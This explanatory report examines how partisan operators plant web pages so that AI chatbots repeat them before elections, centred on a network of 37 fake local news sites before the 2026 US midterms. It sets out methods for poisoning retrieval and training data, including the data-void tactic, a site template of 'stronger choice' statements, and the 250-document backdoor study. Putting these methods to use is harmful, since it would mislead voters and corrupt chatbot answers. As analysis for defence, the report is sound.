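# Partisan Manipulation of AI Chatbots Before the 2026 Elections in Brazil, Israel and the United States

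## What did Semafor report in October 2026?

In October 2026 the American news site Semafor reported that partisan actors were manipulating AI platforms into repeating misinformation ahead of elections in Brazil, Israel and the United States. It added that cybersecurity firms had found thousands of AI-generated websites posing as American local news outlets. Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about politics. Chatbots often search the web before answering and summarise the pages they find, so anyone with a stake in an election has a reason to publish pages for them to find.

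The three votes fell within ten days of one another. Brazil, with an electorate that Nicola, in *Brazil's Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test*, put at 155 million, held the first round of its presidential election on 4 October and the runoff on 25 October. Democracy Now! (2026), in *Brazil Elections*, described the runoff as a tight race between the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and the far-right senator Flávio Bolsonaro, which would settle whether the left kept the presidency. Israel voted on 27 October, with the political future of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu at stake, as Kennedy (2026) reported in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*; it was the country's first election since the massacre of 7 October 2023, as The Jerusalem Post noted in *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI*. The United States held its midterm elections on 3 November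 to decide control of Congress, which the Democrats won, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

The number of voters who consult AI about elections depends on whether reading AI-generated search summaries counts. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism, cites surveys in which about 10 percent of Americans say they get news from chatbots and 60 percent say they read AI-generated summaries of search results. Someone who searches for a candidate on Google and reads the summary at the top has used AI, perhaps without thinking of it that way. In Israel, Kennedy reported, a quarter of respondents to a survey by the country's Internet Association said they were "considering or intending" to use chatbots to decide their vote. According to All Israel News, an earlier study by the association found that 76 percent of Israelis use ChatGPT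 frequently.

### How a web page gets into an answer

The chatbot is the part the user sees. It runs on a language model, a program that produces text using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing, called its training data. The company collects this data before it releases the model, so a page published in October cannot be in the training data of a model that came out in September.

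Web retrieval avoids that limit. The chatbot searches the web while it is answering and summarizes the text of some of the pages it finds. The model itself doesn't change, so the new page has no effect if the user asks the same question with search switched off.

The New York Times reported a simple case from Missouri in *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Dustin Lloyd was running in a Democratic primary for the state legislature. Voters who asked ChatGPT or Gemini about him would get basic information but nothing on his main theme, helping small businesses. After Lloyd published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, the chatbots' answers connected his personal history to his policy goals. They most likely retrieved the page from the web, since companies do not retrain their models to keep up with a short primary campaign.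 Lloyd told the newspaper that the editing had been easier than he imagined and that he now works on it constantly.

Lloyd published the page on his own site under his own name, so nobody was deceived. But the same technique works for someone who hides their identity. A planted website is one that its owner built mainly so that chatbots would find and repeat its content, and it can look like a newspaper or a campaign page. Publishing material for that purpose is called seeding, and concern about it predates these elections. In June 2025, Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* described chatbots absorbing and amplifying falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran had seeded.

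Training and retrieval both depend on crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them for a search engine or an AI company. Site owners can block crawlers, and many news organisations block those of AI companies, according to Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, an article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. It is therefore a little odd for a supposed local newspaper to go out of its way to admit AI crawlers, though plenty of ordinary businesses would also like chatbots to mention them. Johnson describes planted pages as a way to "train" chatbots, in the everyday sense of the word. Pages that appear a few weeks before a vote are more likely to reach chatbots through retrieval, which involves no training.

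The last term, citation, refers to the link a chatbot attaches to an answer to show where the information came from. Johnson reported that Perplexity cited a page on a site called Tarheel State Report as its first source. Researchers like citations because they can count them, but a citation does not prove that the answer repeated the page's message. The chatbot may have taken only a date from the page, or presented the page's claim alongside a contrary one. Chatbots also sometimes borrow from a page without linking to it.

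### The item, claim by claim

This account relies on a four-paragraph Arabic translation of Semafor's item. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm published the translation on 24 October 2026, the day before Brazil's runoff, as *"Semafor": Systematic Manipulation of AI to Steer Elections in America, Israel and Brazil*. Quotations from it here have been translated from English into Arabic and back, so their exact phrasing is unreliable.

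Semafor opened with its broadest claim, that partisan actors were manipulating AI platforms to make them repeat and promote misleading information shortly before decisive elections in the three countries. This implies that the people responsible have a party allegiance, that their efforts work on the chatbots, and that what the chatbots then repeat is misleading. Each of these could be true without the others. The report's four paragraphs give no example of a manipulated chatbot answer from any of the three countries.

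In its second paragraph, Semafor reported that cybersecurity firms had detected thousands of AI-generated sites posing as American local news. One firm, which Semafor did not name, said the sites were written for the AI systems that voters consult rather than for the voters themselves. Nine days earlier, Johnson had reported a very similar observation from VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence company that had found a network of such sites, but nothing shows that VisionHeight was the unnamed firm.

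The remark is a claim about intent, which an outside firm cannot observe and has to infer from the site's text and settings. That inference can still be good. If the prose is too repetitive for any human reader to put up with, and it matches the questions people type into chatbots, the natural explanation is that it was written for machines. Even if the site was written for chatbots, its text may never have reached one.

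Semafor then described Brazil and Israel as trying to control a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of things that never happened. Citing The Times of Israel, it relayed experts' warning that voters are more susceptible to chatbots, which can steer opinions and discourage turnout. The warning is about what chatbots can do and is not a report that anyone had used them this way in either country.

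The experts are unnamed, but the part about turnout is easier to understand alongside the work of Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, who heads the Democracy in the Digital Age programme at the Israel Democracy Institute. In a post on The Times of Israel's blog platform, she argued that modern campaigns care about whether people will vote and whether they will accept the result, as well as whom they prefer. All Israel News quoted her as saying that chatbots "will be used to ask whether to vote and for whom to vote". If she is right, a chatbot can affect an election without changing anyone's preference. In a two-candidate race, persuading an opponent's supporter to stay at home moves the margin by one vote, half as much as converting that supporter, but it may well be easier.

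The item ended with a quotation from Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI. An expert, again unnamed, had told the newsletter that people should stop treating AI safety as a finish line and aim for resilience. This presumably means that some manipulation will always get through, so institutions should prepare to cope with it as well as to prevent it. The advice is sensible enough, but it concerns AI safety in general and doesn't mention elections or websites, so it adds no evidence that manipulation took place.

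### A digest of other people's reporting

Apart from its opening claim, everything in the item came from security firms, The Times of Israel and Transformer. The blog post *Semafor reporters are going to curate the news with AI* describes Signals, a regular Semafor format, as a collection of links that form an umbrella story, with an editor's context to tie them together. The October item reads like a Signals piece, whether or not Semafor labeled it as one. A digest cannot corroborate the reports it condenses, so a security firm's finding is no better supported after a newspaper, Semafor and an Arabic translator have each repeated it.

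The condensed version also blurs which claims apply to which countries. Semafor's sentence on websites is about sites imitating American local news, while its sentence on Brazil and Israel is about deepfakes and includes the general warning about chatbots. The condensed version opens with a sentence covering all three countries and mentions the thousands of websites in the next, so a quick reader will easily and mistakenly conclude that Semafor reported thousands of fake news sites at work in Brazil, Israel and the United States. The presentation in Emarat Al Youm adds to the confusion. The headline uses the word "systematic", which appears nowhere in the four paragraphs. The photograph, which has no connection with chatbots, shows a rally audience watching an AI-generated video of Jair Bolsonaro, the former Brazilian president and Flávio's father.

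The distinction matters because deepfakes are easier to find, since they circulate in public, where opponents and fact-checkers can see them. The day after Israel's election, *Queues That Never Were, Ballots That Were Never Spoiled* (Kahan, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, already described a report by the organisation FakeReporter on the AI-made images and false stories of ballot fraud that had spread during the voting. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, goes to one person, and the next person to ask may get a different one. To find out how chatbots have been answering voters, someone has to question them and record the replies, preferably before the election is over.

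### Five separate questions

Semafor's few sentences run together questions that need different kinds of evidence. A yes to one of them does little to settle the next.

- Do the sites exist? In the United States they do. Besides Johnson, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the broadcaster NPR on sites aimed at key House races. For Brazil and Israel, Semafor did not claim that there were any.
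- How many are there? This depends partly on the unit. One firm may count web addresses and another may count pages, and a single operator can produce a great many of either with AI at almost no cost. "Thousands" means little until it is clear who counted, and what.
- Who runs them? "Partisan" can describe what a site publishes or who owns it. A site that praises one party's candidates might belong to a campaign, to an enthusiast with no ties to it, to a marketing company or to a foreign government. VisionHeight did not attribute its network to anyone, and Huo described the sites in the NPR story as being of unknown origin. On this point Semafor's phrase "partisan actors" goes further than the published evidence did.
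- Do chatbots repeat them? Here the answer can differ from one product to another. Huo found ChatGPT picking up the sites in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them. So "AI platforms" is too broad a term for what happened, even within one country.
- Do votes change? This is much the hardest to establish. A voter has to ask a relevant question, receive an answer that draws on a planted site, believe it, and then vote differently or stay at home, and enough voters have to do so in the same race to matter. It is tempting to notice that the sites in Huo's report favoured Democrats and that Democrats then won. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which voters named government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war among their reasons, and any of those could produce the same result without a single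 planted page.

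## How can a website change what a chatbot says?

When a chatbot searches the web, a new page can appear in its answers within days, usually with a link. A page can also influence a chatbot by becoming part of its training data, but this takes longer and the effects are much harder to trace.

### Through a web search

Chatbots that can search the web often answer without doing so. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies on how web pages come to appear in AI answers, cites a test in which ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8 percent of runs. Google also shows an AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its results page, for only some searches. Another study in the review covered 55,393 trending searches and found an overview on 13.7 percent of them, but on 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. So a voter who types a full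 question about a candidate is probably much more likely to get an AI answer than one who types only the name.

If the system does search, it turns the user's words into one or more queries and collects pages that match. It ranks those pages and passes text from the highest-ranked ones to the language model, which can take in only a limited amount. The model then writes an answer from these passages and adds links to some of the pages. The links look like footnotes but are less reliable. Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four AI search products in which about a quarter of the links did not support the sentence they accompanied.

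A page has to get through every one of these steps, so Martinez writes its overall chance of a citation as a product:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If each factor is one half, the page appears in one answer out of eight. The outcome also varies between attempts. Researchers put the same questions to four AI search engines over 45 days and found that the sources on one day only partly matched those on another. The overlap scored about 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 means identical lists. A screenshot of one striking answer is therefore weak evidence of what other voters saw.

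### Through training data

A page can affect a chatbot through training only if a crawler copies it. The company then filters the copied text and may discard the page. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the remaining text well. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The page has no effect on users until the company releases a model trained on that text, and outsiders generally don't know when the company collected the text or what it kept.

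The finished model also has no record of which pages it learned each thing from. If it repeats a planted claim with search switched off, an investigator can suspect a particular website but will struggle to prove it was the source, because the same claim may have appeared on dozens of others.

The evidence on the American sites of 2026 points to retrieval. Perplexity's link to Tarheel State Report must have come from a live search. Johnson reported that VisionHeight focused mostly on AI answers in Google search, which also depend on what the system finds on the web at the time. The sites also allowed AI companies' crawlers, but that would help with either retrieval or training, so it doesn't show which was involved. Some of the pages may yet end up in training data if they stay online, but VisionHeight's reported findings don't show that this has happened.

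### Data voids

People who plant web pages to change a chatbot's answers have the most influence when the chatbot can find little else on the subject. A data void is a question on which the web has so little material that a few pages can dominate the answer. The idea comes from research on search engines, where Golebiewski and boyd described how people with an agenda find such gaps, or create them by coining a new term, and then fill them.

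Sadeghi, whose employer NewsGuard sells AI companies data on false claims, gives two examples from the war in Ukraine. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages, all but one correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots repeated a story that a Russian strike had killed a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen, who never existed. Before the story spread, the name had appeared online only in connection with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so a chatbot searching for it found little besides the fabrication.

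Gaps like this often occur naturally in local elections. A first-time candidate may never have been in the news, and even a sitting councillor may have no published position on the issue a voter cares about.

In an invented example, Dana Whitlock is running for a city council, and a voter asks a chatbot whether she or her opponent would do more to bring down rents. There are five web pages about Whitlock. The city clerk's list of candidates gives her name and district, and a newspaper story from 2023 quotes her on parking. The other three are on planted websites that look like separate local news outlets, and each says Whitlock is the stronger choice on housing.

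The model learned very little about Whitlock in training, so a search is likely. There are only five pages to find, so the planted ones have almost no competition for a place in the text that the model receives. Martinez names relevance to the question as the most reproducible influence on whether a chatbot uses a page. He cites an experiment in which models, faced with conflicting evidence, gave more weight to how directly a page addressed the question than to signs of credibility such as scientific references. The clerk's list and the parking story are more trustworthy, but only the planted pages are about rents. The chatbot may well answer that local reports favour Whitlock on housing. A more careful one would add that the sources are obscure, or that it found no reliable information.

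Now suppose the voter asks whether the president has brought down rents. The model was trained on many articles about the subject and may not search. If it does, three planted pages must compete with statistical agencies, national newspapers and research institutes to be among the few pages it reads. Even if the model read one, the other pages would probably contradict it.

Some made-up probabilities illustrate the size of the gap. Suppose that when a user asks about Whitlock, the chatbot has a 90 percent chance of searching, a 90 percent chance of then retrieving a given planted page, and a 60 percent chance of citing the page once retrieved. The chance that the answer cites the page is then about 49 percent. For the president, if those chances are 50 percent, 0.1 percent and 20 percent, the result is one in ten thousand. Nearly all of the difference comes from retrieval, since the planted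 page is equally well made in both cases.

Honest pages can fill the gap just as easily. Dustin Lloyd, the Missouri candidate, filled his with a question-and-answer page under his own name, and Whitlock's opponent could do the same in an afternoon. A local newspaper could also help, but its reporting may never reach the chatbot's answer if the paper blocks the crawlers that chatbots rely on.

### Tests with harmless inventions

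Journalists and scientists have planted harmless false claims online to test whether chatbots repeat them. Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page on his website ranking himself among the top hot-dog eaters in technology journalism. According to Gizmodo, chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews reproduced his text almost word for word, and ChatGPT also repeated the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, at least not as quickly. When Gizmodo later put the question to Google, the AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. Google had evidently fixed this case, but only after the stunt became public.

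Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, worked with her team to invent an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time. In early 2024 they put out two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that other scientists have not yet reviewed. Smithsonian magazine reported in *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* that the papers' lead author's name translates as "lying loser", that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and that at least one paper stated outright that it was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini and ChatGPT were treating it as real.

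Some of those answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't include the disease's name. This makes the result more worrying than the hot-dog ranking, because users could be told about the fake disease without having heard of it. The published answers don't establish whether the chatbots retrieved the information from the web or learned it from training data. The short interval suggests retrieval, although the researchers had set out to show how training data spreads misinformation.

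Single cases like these cannot show how often planting works. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled trial. The researchers wrote 90 false but harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, then discarded those that were unsuitable or already covered online, leaving 56. One claim was that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term the researchers had made up.

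The researchers published one web page for each claim, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claim in neutral, enthusiastic and sceptical tones. Planted material appeared in 31 percent of the tests, nearly always with a link. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8 percent of the material they cited or used. Sceptical wording reduced the success rate slightly. The researchers found no large differences between the three chatbots, but their sample was too small to rule out modest ones.

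Where the page stood on the web mattered far more. The researchers put 20 of the pages on an old, established site, where search engines indexed them within two days, and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google. They put the other 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to find. The success rate was 31 percent across all 504 tests, nine per page, and 42.3 percent across the 369 tests that excluded those 15 pages. Both rates come to about 156 successes, so the 15 pages apparently had none. A planted page has no effect on a chatbot until a search engine finds it. Counts of planted websites therefore call for caution, since many of the sites may be invisible to chatbots.

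The 31 percent figure does not apply directly to elections. Guerra and colleagues assumed that something had already prompted the user to ask about the planted subject in roughly the planter's words. People have to hear of a made-up term such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones" before they can ask about it. In an election, the ballot partly meets this condition by giving every voter the candidates' names. But most candidates, unlike a made-up term, have at least some other pages about them. When the researchers tied one claim to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, it surfaced in 11.1 percent of tests. This is consistent with the theory that planted claims surface less often when other pages cover the subject, but the result comes from a single planted page.

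Whether a chatbot mentions something can depend heavily on whether the user names it. Martinez cites a study of 112 start-up companies in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4 percent of their products when the question named them, but brought them up in only 3.32 percent of general requests for a recommendation. If the same pattern holds for little-known candidates, planted pages about Whitlock would mainly affect people who ask about her by name. The comparison is loose, because a council race has a few candidates and a product category may have hundreds of products.

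### When the pages disagree

A chatbot will often retrieve a planted page together with one that contradicts it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how language models handle such conflicts. They put together 7,440 pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people, buildings and events, and attributed each fact to a fictional source. They then asked thirteen models to pick one fact from each pair and measured how much the sources shifted the probability of each answer.

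The models gave the most weight to government agencies, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. The researchers had made up the newspapers by adding invented place names to standard titles, so the models had no reporting to judge and relied on the names alone. Most models also gave slightly more weight to a newspaper from the same place as the subject. A planted site that calls itself a local newspaper could benefit from both tendencies.

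Repetition could overturn the ranking. When two social media accounts made the same claim in separate passages and a government agency contradicted them, all 13 models moved to the social media claim, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. This was mostly due to the repeated text rather than the second source. The shift was still about 30 points when the same account appeared twice, but only about 6 points when the researchers named both accounts above a single passage, and the models then stayed with the government's claim.

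In Whitlock's case, this means that three planted pages with the same message might outweigh one accurate page from the city. The experiment was artificial, though, because the models worked from small tables and, in the main tests, had to pick one of two answers. When the researchers let them decline to answer, most still seldom did. All 13 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the newest dated from early 2025, so current commercial chatbots may be less susceptible. The weakness is at least partly fixable. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only somewhat, but with extra training and a suitable instruction, Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect in one small model by up to 79.2 percent while preserving most of its original ranking of sources.

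### Generative engine optimization

Businesses want chatbots to mention them for the same reasons campaigns do, and much of the research began with businesses. In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" for shaping web content so that it features more prominently in AI-written answers. They modeled the term on search engine optimization, the older practice of getting a page to rank highly on Google. Generative engine optimization can be honest, as when a shop puts its opening hours where a chatbot will find them.

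Their experiment used a benchmark of 10,000 queries. For each query, they gave the top five Google results to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, and had it write an answer. They then rewrote one of the five pages using one of nine methods and measured how much of the new answer came from that page, giving more weight to text near the beginning of the answer. The best method raised the page's average share from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of about 41 percent.

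This became famous as "up to 40 percent", and Martinez complains that people often recast it as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment couldn't support that promise because the researchers gave the model the page as one of only five. The result therefore covers the last factor in the formula above and leaves out the search and the retrieval.

Later research has found less evidence that these services work. In a 2025 benchmark, rewriting pages produced a significant benefit in only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area, none of them in question answering. Gains also shrank as more pages adopted the same methods, as would be expected when pages compete for the same few places. Another test restored the retrieval step, using a collection of 171,003 documents. Rewriting a page's main text reduced its final citations by about 6 percent, because the changes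 made the page harder to find. Martinez concludes that no technique in the literature he reviewed has a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether a page gets found.

Nitsan Daniel, VisionHeight's chief technology officer, told Johnson that the American sites' content was "so well built" to raise the probability of influencing AI models. She may be right about the builder's intention, but the research gives little reason to think that clever construction makes much difference, and some reason to think the sites' heavy repetition could backfire. Guerra and colleagues, analysing existing web pages, found that ChatGPT was less likely to retrieve pages stuffed with the same key phrases. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition helps, but in their experiment the model had already been given the text. Repetition may therefore make a site less likely to be retrieved, but more likely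 to influence the chatbot's answer if it is. If such sites succeed in local races, the main reason is probably that little other information about those races is available.

### Poisoned training data

The best-known experiment on the training route comes from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then an unusual trigger phrase, then a long run of gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger.

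With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The number needed did not grow with the model, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

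In another experiment, the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the effect weakened when training continued on clean data.

The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot support a candidate. The trigger phrase had no established meaning in the rest of the training data, so nothing there contradicted what the model was taught. A claim that a well-known senator took bribes would have to compete with everything else the model had learned about that senator. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour to teach, whereas a political opinion has to come out coherently however voters phrase their questions. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours or larger models. Souly and colleagues also did not test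 whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

In the experiment, the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. An outsider can't ensure that a crawler will copy the pages or that the company's filters will let them through. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle for attackers, and points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could make that page longer.

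The objection about competing text is weaker for someone like Whitlock, whose name is almost as rare as a trigger phrase. A few hundred planted pages might make up nearly everything a model learns about her. Souly and colleagues also mention a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues that is a little closer to politics. In that attack, as few as 100 poisoned examples gave chosen words and phrases a negative slant in a model's output. Those examples were in the data used to teach the model to follow instructions, which is much smaller than a crawl of the web and harder for an outsider to reach. No one has tested whether ordinary web pages could do the same to a candidate's name.

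Even if campaigns could influence a model by planting pages in its training data, most would not have time. A council election will usually be over before any model trained on those pages is released. Governments can wait longer, and an operation that publishes continuously, as the Kremlin-backed Pravda network does, can wait for later models.

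## What were the fake local news sites found before the US midterms?

In the weeks before the midterms, the Israeli threat intelligence firm VisionHeight found a network of 37 websites that looked like local news and opinion outlets in six states. The sites were set up on 15 September 2026, seven weeks before the vote, and most of the candidates they promoted were Democrats. VisionHeight described the network in a blog post on 14 October, and Johnson published an interview with Nitsan Daniel, one of the firm's founders, the next day. NPR published its own investigation on 30 October, four days before the election. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises NPR's findings. Neither VisionHeight nor NPR said who built the sites.

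### Names, pairs and templates

Several of the sites were named after state nicknames, including Wolverine State Report for Michigan, Peach State Bulletin for Georgia, and Tarheel State Report, which Perplexity cited, for North Carolina. According to Johnson, each state usually had five or six sites. Some looked like hard news outlets and others like opinion pages, and they cited one another, which made a claim on one site appear to be backed by another local outlet.

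According to NPR, ten of the 37 sites posed as local newspapers, and each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race. Another ten sites each covered only a different one of these candidates, publishing opinion articles that urged people to vote for that candidate. If the opinion sites are also among the 37, that leaves 17. One of the other sites, Wolverine State Report, covered five candidates for city councils in Michigan. Others covered races for secretary of state, the official who runs elections in many states, and for judicial posts.

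The pairs imitate the way a real newspaper separates its reporting from its opinion pages. But when one person runs both sites, an opinion article that cites the news site is citing its own author, and a chatbot could easily miss this. Schuster and colleagues found that models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it, so the extra copies of a claim may help the operator more than the citations do. Search engines treat links from other sites as a sign that a page matters, but links between sites that are a few weeks old and that hardly anyone else links to probably count for little.

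Much of the text was formulaic. Johnson described statements that a candidate "is the stronger choice" for voters who care about housing, taxes or some other issue, repeated hundreds of times with slight changes of wording for each issue. He thought the result did not resemble journalism, or anything a person would find coherent or compelling. Producing text in this volume takes little effort, since a template with 20 candidates and 15 issues yields 300 statements, and a language model can pad each one into an article in seconds.

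The template makes more sense as a set of answers to chatbot users' questions. Someone asking about a local race may well ask about an issue, such as which candidate would do more to make housing affordable. If each pairing of candidate and issue has its own statement, one of them will directly answer almost any such question. The planted pages about Dana Whitlock, the invented council candidate, had the same advantage.

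### The Kalamazoo Beacon

The Kalamazoo Beacon was one of the ten sites posing as newspapers. It described its coverage as "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan, and the issues shaping lakeshore communities." But all 16 stories NPR found on the site were about Sean McCann, his policy positions or his record as a state legislator. McCann was a Democrat running for the House in Michigan's 4th congressional district, which includes Kalamazoo.

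Bot Mutiny reports that the Beacon also labelled its articles as "news articles" in the site's source code. Visitors don't see such labels, but search engines and other programs can use them to sort pages by type, which is why real newspapers include them. On the Beacon, the label marked promotional material about one candidate as news. The operator may not have chosen the label deliberately, since publishing software can add it automatically, but the effect is the same.

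McCann had a record in the state legislature, and a close House contest attracts reporters, so his race was not a data void in the way a council race can be. But even if there are plenty of articles about him, only a few may set out what he would do about the cost of living, leaving a chatbot with few sources for that question. The Beacon's 16 stories covered his positions, so they suited questions that specific. When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in the district cared about affordability, it put McCann first and linked to the Beacon.

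The other nine newspaper sites apparently followed the same plan, with one candidate each. This is an odd way to deceive human readers, who can see from the front page that every headline is about the same person. But a chatbot retrieves one or two articles and may never process the front page. A single story about McCann's plans for the cost of living looks much more normal on its own than beside 15 others about him.

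### Signs that machines were the intended readers

The easiest evidence to check is in the sites' settings. Website owners can tell crawlers which pages they may copy, usually in a text file named robots.txt. Crawlers generally copy pages unless the owner forbids it, so an owner who doesn't mind AI crawlers doesn't need to list them. The sites in this network expressly allowed a long list of AI crawlers anyway, which means that whoever wrote the list, or chose the tool that generated it, had AI companies in mind.

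Every site also had a file named llms.txt, which listed its articles in plain text so that a program could find them all without working through the menus, styling and code of ordinary web pages. Human visitors have no reason to open the file. Alisha Ukani, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites do not have such a file.

The llms.txt file is good evidence that the builder wanted AI systems to read the articles, but poor evidence that they did. Crawlers can ignore the file, and chatbots can find the articles through an ordinary search without it. Some website software also creates the file automatically, so finding it on a single site would mean very little. It is stronger evidence of intent on 37 sites that also list AI crawlers by name and repeat the same sentence hundreds of times.

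The question-and-answer format of many articles is a weaker sign. It suits retrieval because a heading can match a user's question almost word for word, with the answer directly below. But FAQ pages existed long before chatbots, and Dustin Lloyd's page for his campaign in Missouri used the format openly.

The opinion articles urged voters to support a candidate, which is some evidence that the sites were not meant only for chatbots. The operator may have hoped that chatbots would repeat the argument to voters, or may have welcomed both human and machine readers. It would help to know whether the operator tried to attract people through advertising or social media, since someone interested only in chatbots would have no need to.

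Daniel argued in her interview with Johnson that fake websites in earlier elections needed people to visit them, whereas these were a way into the AI systems that people already use. If she is right, planted websites avoid what has usually been the hardest part of an influence operation, attracting an audience, though they still have to turn up in a chatbot's search. Johnson notes that most campaigns of this sort on social media gain little or no traction with Americans.

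### Evidence of a single operator

Anyone who wants a website at its own address has to register a domain name, and the registry records the date. The site also needs a digital certificate so that browsers can connect to it securely, and the companies that issue certificates list them in public logs. Anyone can look up both records without access to the site or its owner.

VisionHeight gathered these records for the 37 sites. Andreas Sjöstedt, who co-founded the forensics firm Erebus and had no part in VisionHeight's work, did the same. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's account, the records show that the operator set up all the sites on 15 September and registered 36 of them within eight minutes. That averages about one every 13 seconds, which suggests a bulk order or an automated script.

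If unrelated people had each registered one of these sites at a random time during the same 30 days, each site would have had about a 1 in 5,400 chance of being registered in a particular eight-minute period. It would be practically impossible for 36 sites to be registered in that period by coincidence.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the registration times to choose the sites. Hundreds of unrelated people register domain names in any eight minutes, so a list based on registration times would show a tight cluster even if the sites had different owners. Besides being registered close together, these sites cited one another, used the same formula about the "stronger choice", and had the same unusual file for AI systems. Together, this evidence makes a single operator by far the most likely explanation, although that operator could be several people working together.

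The articles also went up in batches during September and October, whereas a working local paper publishes news as it happens. VisionHeight took the volume as a sign that the operator had used AI to fill out the material. This is plausible but less certain than the registration times, because a simple program that swaps names and issues in a template could produce much of the repetition without a language model.

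Sjöstedt's involvement matters because VisionHeight sells threat intelligence and benefits when people take a threat seriously. His reported check means that nobody has to rely on the firm's word for the dates, but it does not cover the firm's view of whom the sites were for. That view remains an inference, though NPR's own examination of the sites supports it.

Investigators can also connect sites through their code. WLRN (2026), a public broadcaster in South Florida, reported in May on a separate group of supposed news sites that Casey Frechette, a journalism professor at the University of South Florida, had examined. He found signs that the South Florida Standard, the Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download had come from the same source code, and was "99% confident" that one operator managed them all. Shared code alone is weaker evidence of a common operator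 than dozens of registrations within minutes of each other, because unrelated customers may buy the same website template.

### Whom the sites favoured, and who denied involvement

Knowing that one operator ran the sites does not identify that operator. The company that sold the domain names should have a customer account and payment record, but such companies commonly hide their customers' details from the public, and journalists cannot force them to release any records. NPR could not find or reach the operators.

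The choice of candidates is the main clue to who ran the network. All ten House candidates with their own newspaper sites were Democrats, and so were most of the others the network promoted, apart from some candidates for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships. Whoever ran it therefore probably wanted Democrats to win, and could have been a campaign, a wealthy supporter or a consultant who hoped to sell the method afterwards. A hoax meant to embarrass Democrats would look similar, but the hoaxer would have had to spend weeks promoting opponents in close races.

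JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona Democrat and one of the candidates the network promoted, told NPR that she was not behind the websites and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House, said by phone that it was not involved. Bot Mutiny reports that McCann and three super PACs that support Democrats (House Majority PAC, American Bridge 21st Century and Tomorrow Together) did not respond to NPR. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but generally may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

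These answers rule out few of the people who could have been behind the sites. Because of the restriction on coordination, a candidate could honestly know nothing about websites that a friendly group had paid for. Mendoza's denial is therefore weak evidence about anyone outside her own campaign, and the committee's denial does not cover every donor or consultant who supports its candidates. The silence of the others is not an admission, since NPR had reason to ask them only because they had an interest in the result, as did many others whom NPR could not have contacted.

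Daniel told Johnson that she cared less about who ran the operation and what they ultimately wanted than about how easily others, foreign or domestic, could copy it. That is a reasonable priority for a security company, since defending against the operation would take the same measures either way. Voters have more reason to care who was responsible, because many would regard a site from an overenthusiastic local supporter very differently from an identical one paid for by a foreign government. VisionHeight's findings do not rule out either possibility.

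### Six states or fourteen?

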